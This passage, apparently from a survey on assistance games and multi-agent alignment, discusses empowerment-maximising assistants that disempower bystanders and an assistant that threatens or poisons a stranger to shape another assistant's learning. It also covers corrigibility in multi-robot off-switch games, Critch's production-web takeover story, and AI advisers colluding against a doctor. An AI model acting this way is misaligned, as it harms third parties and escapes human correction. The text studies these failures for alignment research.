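The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box into the hallway. The bystander lost influence because the assistant's objective gave it no reason to prefer the harmless way of helping. Freezing is more troubling because nobody rewarded the assistant for disabling people. It learned to do so only because this went along with higher empowerment for the user.

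To check whether the result depended on the goal's location, the group made 110 versions of the push-and-pull grid by moving the goal and a key needed to enter it. The empowering assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box across.

Those 110 versions shared the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so they are not 110 independent tests. The group also generated whole layouts at random, and between 27 and 96 percent of them showed disempowerment. The share depended strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities, and on the layout. The generator started the user in a place with few exits, put boxes next to it, and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the assistant had room to improve the user's position and to worsen the bystander's. The percentages therefore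 don't estimate how often the effect would occur in a home or a hospital, but they do show that it isn't confined to a few hand-drawn grids.

A more capable assistant does not always do more harm. The assistant that could only push boxes was a weaker helper than the one that could also pull them, yet it hurt the bystander about as much. It could also make mistakes it could not undo. Extra abilities give an assistant more ways to harm a bystander, but also more ways to help the user without harming the bystander. Which of these it learns depends on its objective.

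### How far this applies to assistance games

These assistants differ from those in the standard assistance game because they maximise the user's empowerment and hold no beliefs about θ, so they cannot learn what she wants from anything she does. The simulated people plan routes around obstacles but never change their strategy to inform or correct the assistant, whereas a real bystander could complain and a real user could tell the assistant to move the box.

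Results from the four objectives that ignore goals are therefore only indirect evidence about assistants that learn preferences. Some of the harm may occur because the assistant doesn't know the user's goal. An assistant trying to keep every option open for its user has a reason to rearrange parts of the grid she will never visit. If it knew her destination, it could clear a single path and leave the rest alone.

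Disempower-Grid also allows an objective that is more directly relevant to assistance games. It rewards the assistant for making the user likely to reach her goal. The assistant knows where that goal is, so it is roughly like an assistant that has finished learning θ, if θ contains only the destination. Such an assistant is less likely to interfere with the bystander by accident. But when the quickest way to help the user involves blocking the hallway, the assistant has no reason to avoid blocking it, and better learning would not change that.

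A preference-learning assistant gives the bystander one protection that the empowering assistant does not, because it takes into account any concern its principal may have for the bystander. If it is unsure whether she cares, it has a reason to ask before it blocks the hallway, or to choose a harmless alternative that serves her equally well. The protection is only as strong as her concern and disappears if she is indifferent, which was Russell's worry about the loyal assistant.

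### What protecting the bystander costs

The simplest remedy is to count the bystander too. The group tried "joint empowerment", in which the assistant maximises the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 versions where the original assistant had done harm, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and had no significant effect in the rest. This worked better than the group had expected, but the user's reward fell significantly while the bystander's rose. The 2025 abstract by Yang and colleagues had described extensions that could empower one person without harming another, but the later results show that protecting the bystander may leave the user worse off.

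She was still better off than with an assistant that acted at random. The question is how much help she should give up, and equal weights are only one answer. Suppose the assistant gives the bystander's empowerment a weight of w. It then takes an action that gains the user g and costs the bystander h only if g is greater than wh. In the hallway, where stepping aside would have helped the user just as much, any weight above zero is enough to stop the assistant from pushing the box. With w equal to 1, it also gives up a gain of 1 bit for the user to spare the bystander a loss of 1.1. A small weight would remove the pointless harm at little cost to her, but would allow harm that benefits her a great deal. (This is a simple extension of the group's objective and not one of their results.)

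Joint empowerment also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do. This is easy with one simulated person on a grid, but much harder in a busy ward. Empowerment can also be a poor measure of what people lose. The group's estimate varies a person's first move, lets everyone move at random afterwards, and records where that person ends up. If a bystander wants to sit quietly in one place and the assistant makes that place unbearable, she loses nothing by this measure as long as she can still walk away.

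Another approach is to limit the assistant's side effects on the world. Restricting what the assistant can do may be a poor way to achieve this, since in the push-only grid it reduced the help and left the harm about the same. Penalizing the effects themselves might work better, but freeing a trapped user also changes the world, so the penalty would have to distinguish moving a box out of her way from moving it into someone else's. The group suggests combining empowerment with inference about people's general goals, or with social norms, so that the assistant would avoid leaving boxes in hallways.

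The group leaves open whether an assistant should accept a worse result for its user to protect someone else. If it should, Russell's proposal to compensate Harriet would have to cover both the hours her assistant spends helping strangers and the help she loses each time the assistant takes a slower route to keep out of a stranger's way.

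## Several assistants acting at once

In the grid experiments, the bystander had no assistant. Suppose instead that everyone has one. Harriet's assistant is trying to book the last table at a restaurant for her, and Tom's is trying to book it for him. Whether Harriet's assistant should book now, wait or look elsewhere depends on what Tom's assistant will do, which depends on what it has learned about Tom.

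The standard assistance game has only two players, a human and an assistant. Everything else goes into T, the fixed rule that gives the probability of each next state. A second assistant doesn't fit in T, because it learns and may respond to what the first one does. If the players have different payoffs, there is also no single total for them to maximise, so researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A game may have several equilibria, and every player may prefer some other result to all of them.

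In the standard game, Harriet never gains by misleading her assistant, because they share a payoff. She may have a reason to mislead it once it deals with other people's assistants. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) analyses this possibility in games between learning agents. When Harriet's assistant haggles with a hotel's, for instance, she may get a better price if her assistant believes she cares less about the room than she does.

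### Changing what another assistant learns

An assistant that cares how another assistant behaves has a reason to care what that assistant learns. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) points out that it may therefore manipulate the person whose feedback trains the other assistant. Earlier work had mostly considered an assistant manipulating its own principal.

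Ward (2021), in slides titled *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, describes the problem with an influence diagram, in which each node is a fact about the world, a decision or a reward. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker observes, and the other arrows show what depends on what. An agent may have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that thing to its reward. In an ordinary assistance game, a path runs from θ through the human's action to the assistant's action, which is how the assistant learns.

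With two teams, Harriet's assistant may have an incentive to manipulate Tom if the diagram contains both of these paths:

- Harriet's assistant acts → Tom acts → Tom's assistant acts → Harriet's reward
- Harriet's assistant acts → Tom's reward

Along the upper path, changing what Tom says can benefit Harriet by changing what his assistant does. The lower path gives her assistant a way to put pressure on Tom. But the arrows show only that an influence is possible, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the payoffs. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), existing work on incentives in such diagrams covered only one agent making one decision. Ward's criterion can therefore suggest where manipulation might occur, but it doesn't establish that it will.

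The paper's example resembles Harriet's paperclip game, but with vaccines and two teams. The payoff to team j is

R_j = θ_j N₁ + (1 − θ_j) N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of vaccines of each type that exist at the end, whoever made them. Each human says which type they prefer. Each assistant then makes either 90 of one type or 50 of each. Harriet's assistant can also commit itself in advance to destroying all the vaccines unless Tom keeps quiet.

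Suppose both assistants initially consider every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Harriet says she prefers type 1, so her assistant's average estimate of her θ is 0.75. Tom prefers type 2, and his θ is 0.25. If he says he prefers type 2, his assistant makes 90 of type 2. If he says nothing, its average estimate stays at 0.5, and it makes the mixture because it expects 50 from that and only 45 from making 90 of one type.

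| What happens | Harriet's payoff | Tom's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both humans answer honestly | 90 | 90 |
| Tom keeps quiet because of the threat | 117.5 | 72.5 |
| The assistant carries out the threat | 0 | 0 |

(The rules are from the paper, but these payoffs are calculated here, with Harriet's θ set at 0.75.) Tom does best to give in. Harriet would lose everything if her assistant carried out the threat, so the threat works only because the assistant can commit to it in advance. The assistant is loyal to Harriet in the way that worried Russell, and nobody gave it a bad objective. It has found that the easiest way to change what Tom's assistant does is to cut off what that assistant learns. In an informal account that Ward published under the same title in 2022, Harriet's assistant poisons Tom instead of threatening him.

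Ward also proves that if someone can make Tom behave in any way they like, and the behaviour they choose doesn't depend on what he wants, his behaviour reveals nothing about his preferences. Ward adds that this holds even if nobody manipulates Tom, as long as an observer can't tell whether someone has. That second claim is too strong for an observer who works with probabilities. Suppose Tom is equally likely to prefer either type, and there is an even chance that someone has forced him to say "type 1". When he says it, the probability that he prefers type 1 rises from one half to two thirds, so his assistant still learns something, though less than it would from a free answer.

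### Assuming that people want similar things

Ward and colleagues propose that designers give each assistant a "shared value prior", the assumption that everyone's θ is nearly the same:

|θ_Harriet − θ_Tom| < ε.

Harriet's assistant can then learn something about Harriet from Tom's honest answer. An assistant manipulates a stranger's choice when it gains more from changing that choice than from seeing what the stranger would have chosen otherwise. The assumption makes seeing the unmanipulated choice more valuable, so the assistant has less incentive to manipulate it.

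In the vaccine game, ε has to be at most 1/18. Making 90 of type 1 is worth 90θ, making 90 of type 2 is worth 90(1 − θ), and the mixture is worth 50, so the mixture is best when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9. If Harriet and Tom name different types, their values of θ are on opposite sides of 1/2. If those values also differ by less than 1/18, both are within 1/18 of 1/2, where the mixture is best. Harriet's assistant can learn this only if Tom is free to answer. People this similar also have little to disagree about, since they usually name the same type, and Tom's assistant then makes 90 vaccines that Harriet wants too.

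The assumption can do harm if it is false. Suppose only Harriet's assistant holds it, and the true values are 0.75 and 0.25 as before. When Tom names the other type, her assistant wrongly concludes that she is nearly indifferent and makes the mixture, while Tom's assistant makes 90 of type 2. Harriet gets 72.5 and Tom gets 117.5, as if his assistant had threatened her. Ward and colleagues argue that designers will adopt the assumption out of self-interest because it gives their assistants more information, but this argument holds only where the assumption is roughly true.

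The paper itself lists other weaknesses. Some manipulation is informative, since whether Tom gives in to a threat is evidence of what he wants. Influence may also be worth more to an assistant than information. And an assistant that values Tom's answers may interrogate him to get as many as possible.

Rohin Shah objected in a comment that the remedy is temporary at best. Once Harriet's assistant has learned all it can about her, it gains nothing more from Tom's answers and starts to manipulate him. This is Yudkowsky's point about the fully updated assistant, applied to a stranger's freedom instead of an off switch. Ward agreed and was unsure about endorsing the proposal, but thought an assumption that encourages cooperation was the right type of solution. Ward had found nothing more robust, and expected that if there were many assistants, they would have incentives to manipulate one another.

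### Two machines and one supervisor

Several machines may also work for the same person. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two machines. Each can take action α, take action β, or ask the human to choose between them. With probability p, the human is rational and picks the best available option. Otherwise the human picks the worst. The human follows this fixed rule and doesn't anticipate the machines' strategies.

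In one of their examples, two industrial robots don't know which of two resources, glass and metal, each should process. Both robots and the human share the following payoffs.

| First robot, second robot | Human wants glass, metal | Human wants metal, glass |
|---|---|---|
| Glass, metal | 4 | 1 |
| Metal, glass | 1 | 4 |
| Both glass | 3 | 3 |
| Both metal | 2 | 2 |

If both robots ask, the payoff is 4 with a rational human and 1 with an irrational one. If only one asks, a rational human chooses the better of the two results still possible, and an irrational human chooses the worse. Dable-Heath and colleagues call the game corrigible if both robots ask in its only Nash equilibrium. This condition is demanding because a second equilibrium in which a robot acts without asking would violate it.

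Let r be the probability that both robots give to the left-hand column. From the payoffs, one can work out that the game is corrigible only if

(2 − 2p)/(2 − p) < r < p/(2 − p).

With a human who is rational 80 percent of the time, the first robot alone would ask whenever r is between 1/9 and 2/3, and the second whenever r is between 1/3 and 8/9. Each applies the same rule as the assistant in the hotel example. The pair is corrigible only where the two ranges overlap, between 1/3 and 2/3, so supervision of the whole system fails sooner than supervision of either part. If the human is rational less than two thirds of the time, no value of r makes the pair corrigible. (The paper shows these regions in a diagram. The formula is derived here.)

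So far the robots have had the same beliefs. Dable-Heath and colleagues note that machines can conflict even when everyone has the same preferences, if the machines disagree about what those preferences are. Suppose the first robot is sure that the human wants glass and metal, in that order, and the second is sure of the reverse. Both process glass, and the payoff is 3 whichever robot is right. If the robots swap beliefs, both process metal and the payoff is 2. Two well-informed robots would have earned 4. This is a failure of coordination more than a conflict, since neither robot is trying to defeat the other and both would benefit from sharing their beliefs. It matters for assistance games because two assistants that learn from the same person at different times could easily reach different conclusions about her.

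### When a more reliable human gets fewer questions

In the robots' game, each robot's better action doesn't depend on what the other does. Dable-Heath and colleagues also consider robots that are unsure whether they are in a game like this or one where their interests conflict. In the conflicting game, one robot gains by choosing the same action as the other, and the other gains by choosing differently, so no pair of fixed actions is stable. The researchers found that, under some conditions, a robot becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational.

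The conflicting game on its own shows how this can happen. For p between one half and 1, it has an equilibrium in which the machine that wants to differ asks with probability p and the machine that wants to match asks with probability 2(1 − p). As p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the probability that the machine that wants to match asks falls from 80 percent to 20 percent. In this type of equilibrium, each machine randomises so that the other cannot do better by changing its strategy. Each machine's payoffs therefore determine how often the other asks, and making the human more reliable changes those payoffs too.

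The finding may depend on an unrealistic assumption about the human. The four possible results of the conflicting game give the machines payoffs of 2 and 3, 3 and 2, 4 and 1, or 1 and 4. Yet when both machines ask a rational human, the model gives each of them 4, which no pair of actions can produce. The model assumes that the human chooses separately in each machine's favour. This is harmless when the machines share a payoff, but not when their payoffs conflict. If the human had to pick one of the four results, the same pattern might not appear.

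Dable-Heath and colleagues also expect two machines that learn from the human's answers to come to agree about what the human wants and then, like a fully updated assistant, stop asking. They suggest limiting how far the machines may move from their original beliefs, though the machines would then serve their particular owner less well.

### A defender that should ask and an attacker that won't

In another version, only one machine should accept supervision. A program defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask a human before it acts. The designers want it to ask because it may have access to critical systems and might disrupt them to remove the attacker. The human knows what each outcome is worth to the defender and has seen the attacker's move, while the defender is uncertain about both.

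Dable-Heath and colleagues proved that the defender asks the human when asking has a higher expected payoff than either of its own two moves, averaged over the games it might be in and the attacker's possible moves. As in the original off-switch game, any real doubt is enough reason to ask a perfectly rational human, and there is no reason to ask a human who picks at random. The defender also has no reason to ask a human who always picks the worse move. If the defender knows which attack is coming, the condition reduces to the rule for the hotel.

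They expect defenders with more possible moves to ask less often, because a fallible human's answer is then less useful. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the human. An attacker that did know could try to deceive the human instead of the program, the type of manipulation Ward describes.

### Good assistants and bad results

Andrew Critch, who wrote *Servant of Many Masters* with Russell, has argued since 2020 that making each machine serve its own user well would not be enough to keep people safe. His report with David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), relates 29 areas of AI research to the risk of human extinction. According to CHAI's 2020 announcement, it introduces "prepotence", a property weaker than superintelligence that would probably appear earlier and could already threaten human existence. In a Future of Life Institute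 interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch discussed the view that such a threat is most likely to come from externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction.

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, rated research areas by how much work in them would help to prevent such outcomes. Preference learning, which assistance games depend on, scored 1 out of 10. Computational social choice, the study of how groups can make decisions, scored 7, and work on holding AI developers and systems accountable scored 8. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. Critch's reasoning is that companies will pay for machines that understand their customers, but nobody has the same commercial reason to work out how millions of such machines will affect one another.

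Part of the argument is that to be 55 percent sure that a million operations will all avoid some disaster, one has to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each, on average. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't mean that a million separate things must each be nearly perfect. If the operations are copies of one program running in similar conditions, they will mostly be safe or unsafe together, so one well-founded judgement about the program covers them all. The calculation has more force when conditions differ or keep changing, as they would if the copies reacted to one another.

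Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates their managers' jobs, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, and they do so too fast for banks and regulators to follow. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show that the companies are doing harm. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, it is too late to stop the companies, and resources such as farmland and drinking water run out.

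Critch then changes some details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers or banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending is the same. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, almost regardless of who is in front. Competitive pressure has the same effect in the production web. Correcting or shutting down one company's system would leave room for another to take its place. Critch concludes that, in addition to making individual systems safe, people should work on the pressure itself and on ways for companies to cooperate.

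Ward's vaccine game shows that machines can each serve their own principal perfectly and still produce a result that no principal wants, as the argument requires. In a version without the threat, Harriet and Tom have strong and opposite preferences, which their assistants know exactly. Each assistant makes 90 of its principal's favourite, because that is better for its principal whatever the other assistant does. This produces 90 of each type, and each person's payoff is 90. If both assistants had made the mixture, there would have been 100 of each type, and each payoff would have been 100. (This calculation follows from the rules of the game and is not a published result.) Learning θ more accurately cannot help here, because both assistants already know it.

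This shows much less than the production web does. Harriet and Tom lose a tenth of what they could have had, and their assistants would have a strong incentive to make a deal. Critics of Critch's story doubt that it could end as it does if the machines were loyal. A company's system that served its owners would hand over resources when they asked and warn them well before the water ran out, since preventing that would be its goal as much as theirs. On this view, the companies in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, and aligning each one better would prevent the disaster.

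One answer is that alignment is a matter of degree. A board may meet its automated chief executive every week at first, then find that the meetings slow the company down and tell the machine to carry on without them. The machine obeys, and its decisions gradually become worse for people. Every board would like all the others to stop delegating in this way, but none can safely stop alone. The critics reply that a machine that keeps its board content while leading it to a terrible outcome is a standard example of misalignment.

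They also doubt that caring about people would put a company at much of a disadvantage. Suppose one company reinvests 95 percent of its income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99 percent. If growth is proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the company's share of the economy will have fallen by only about 31 percent by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. This is reassuring about slow competition between businesses that respect one another's property, but less so about a race in which a few weeks' delay decides who controls a market or wins a war.

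Much of the disagreement is about whether loyal assistants could make and enforce agreements before competition did serious damage. Making each assistant loyal would be enough only if they could, because people could then leave the design of cooperation to them. In the vaccine game, Harriet's assistant would need to know that Tom's would keep its side of the deal, and it would not learn how to find that out from an assistance game. Critch reports that Russell also sees learning human preferences as something a technological society as a whole has to achieve.

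### Assistants trained as if alone

Developers could prepare assistants for one another during training. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that the usual methods do the opposite, because they depend on three assumptions:

- The world that produces the data is not affected by what the machine does.
- The world after release resembles the world during training and testing.
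- Other people and machines are patterns to predict, and do not respond strategically.

In the paper's opening example, three competing booking systems learn to get more tables for their users by making reservations they don't intend to keep. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs respond to demand that isn't real. Each system does well by its own objective, but by the end of the evening "fully booked" restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

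In the notation of the assistance game, the rule T comes to depend on the machine's own policy π, because others adapt to that policy. Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting difference in performance the train-test-deploy gap. They also think that trying to exploit a pattern tends to destroy it, and that a more capable machine will destroy it faster because others have more reason to adapt.

When a machine relies on a pattern in others' behavior, they have reason to change it only if they lose by keeping it. A restaurant may lose by trusting reservations, for example, but drivers have no reason to change sides because a machine relies on everyone driving on the right. The paper reports no new experiment, so it doesn't measure how large the gap is. It supports its position with earlier findings, including studies in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level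 without communicating.

Their criticism applies to the assistance games that researchers have solved. AssistanceZero was trained with one simulated builder in a world where nothing else reacted. Its training included no second assistant, such as one working on the house next door. According to Trivedi and colleagues, adding more types of simulated builder would not fix this if none of them adapts to the assistant. They want developers to test machines against other agents that adapt, and to design rules and institutions to govern their interactions. They do not specify how quickly these agents should adapt or which equilibrium the test should reward.

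### Competition as a safeguard

A more hopeful possibility is that machines with different faults will keep one another honest. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who asks several AI advisers how to treat a patient. Drug companies sponsor the advisers, and each adviser wants patients to do well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. The figures below are illustrative and not from the paper.

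| Patient needs, patient gets | Company A's adviser | Company B's adviser | Average of the two | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A, B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B, A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B, B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each adviser always prefers its own drug, so neither is well aligned with the doctor. But their biases cancel, and the average of their payoffs is exactly the doctor's. Collina and colleagues require something weaker. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action a and state of the world y

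| Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε,

where Uᵢ is adviser i's utility and u is the doctor's. The smaller ε is, the better some mixture of the advisers represents her.

They proved that in every Nash equilibrium among the advisers, the doctor's expected utility is at most 2ε below what a single, perfectly aligned adviser would give her. This holds if such an adviser could always lead her to the best action, or if she tests all the advisers and then uses only the one that serves her best. A third version, in which she reports her beliefs truthfully and chooses with some random error, adds further terms to the possible loss.

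The table shows why this works. Suppose patients are equally likely to need either drug, neither adviser reveals anything, and the doctor always prescribes A. Her average utility is 0.5, while company A's adviser gets 0.8 and company B's gets 0.2. If B's adviser starts telling her the truth, she prescribes the right drug every time. Her average and that of B's adviser both rise to 0.6, so silence was not an equilibrium. In general, if honest advice would raise the doctor's utility by more than 2ε, it would also raise the weighted average of the advisers' utilities, so at least one adviser must gain by giving it.

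### Whether the advisers' faults cancel

The guarantee is only as good as the condition. Collina and colleagues suggest that it could arise by accident, if developers all aim at the user's preferences and miss in random directions. They prove that with |A| actions and |Y| states, the plain average is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of advisers exceeds

(ln(2|A||Y|) − ln δ) / 2ε².

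For 10 actions, 100 states, an ε of 0.05 and a probability of 95 percent, the formula gives about 2,120 advisers. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the formula offers little assurance to someone choosing among half a dozen companies. It also assumes independent errors, and developers who use similar data and methods may well make similar mistakes.

Their experiments tested whether a mixture of models matches people better than any one model does. They wrote 100 variants of a prompt and had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under each. The best weighted mixture had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single variant. For film ratings, the reduction was 71 to 75 percent, depending on how they restricted the weights. The plain average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single variant. They found a similar advantage for mixtures when they compared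 nine language models' answers to opinion polls with those of real respondents.

These results support the general idea but don't show that ε is small. The theorem holds only if the mixture is close for every action in every state. The experiments measured average error, which can be low even if a few errors are very large. In the ethics test, the "human" was itself a prompted language model.

They also computed equilibria for small games with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and often better. Adding a second adviser usually improved the user's result significantly. The user in these games knew exactly how each adviser behaved.

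### What collusion would change

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof therefore relies on each adviser being free to act independently, and Collina and colleagues do not model advisers that act together. The condition itself offers some protection against collusion. If ε is zero, any scheme that leaves the doctor worse off than honest advice also lowers the weighted average of the advisers' utilities, so it must hurt at least one adviser with a positive weight. In the table, honesty gives each adviser 0.6. If the two companies agreed to keep the doctor ignorant and split the market equally, each would get only 0.5.

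The protection fails if the advisers can pay one another and their weights differ. Suppose the doctor's utility is 0.8 times one adviser's plus 0.2 times the other's. A scheme that costs the first 0.1 and gains the second 0.3 costs the doctor 0.02. If the second pays the first 0.15, both advisers come out ahead. They could also enforce a scheme by threatening to punish whoever told her the truth. The advisers in the paper choose their behaviour once, so nobody can punish them later, but companies that compete for years can. (These examples extend the model and are not published results.)

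An interest that all the advisers share would do harm even if they never cooperated. If both drug companies gained an extra 0.1 whenever a patient took any drug, no weighting of the companies' interests could cancel it. With the best choice of c, ε would be 0.05, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1, half the difference between the right drug and the wrong one. The pricing programs that Trivedi and colleagues cite raise a similar problem, because every seller gains from higher prices and no mixture of sellers represents the buyer. Trivedi and colleagues add that competition encourages cooperation only when the parties meet repeatedly, can recognise one another and can punish bad conduct, while AI systems often act through intermediaries or under changing identities. But the same conditions help sellers to collude, so creating those conditions would not necessarily help the buyer.

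The model also assumes that the doctor knows how each adviser behaves in every conversation, draws the correct conclusions from what it tells her and acts on them. Collina and colleagues describe this as highly stylised and want methods that demand less of the user. The theorem on interfering policies relied on the same assumption about an overseer. Competition may give one adviser a reason to tell the doctor the truth, but she still has to work out which one.
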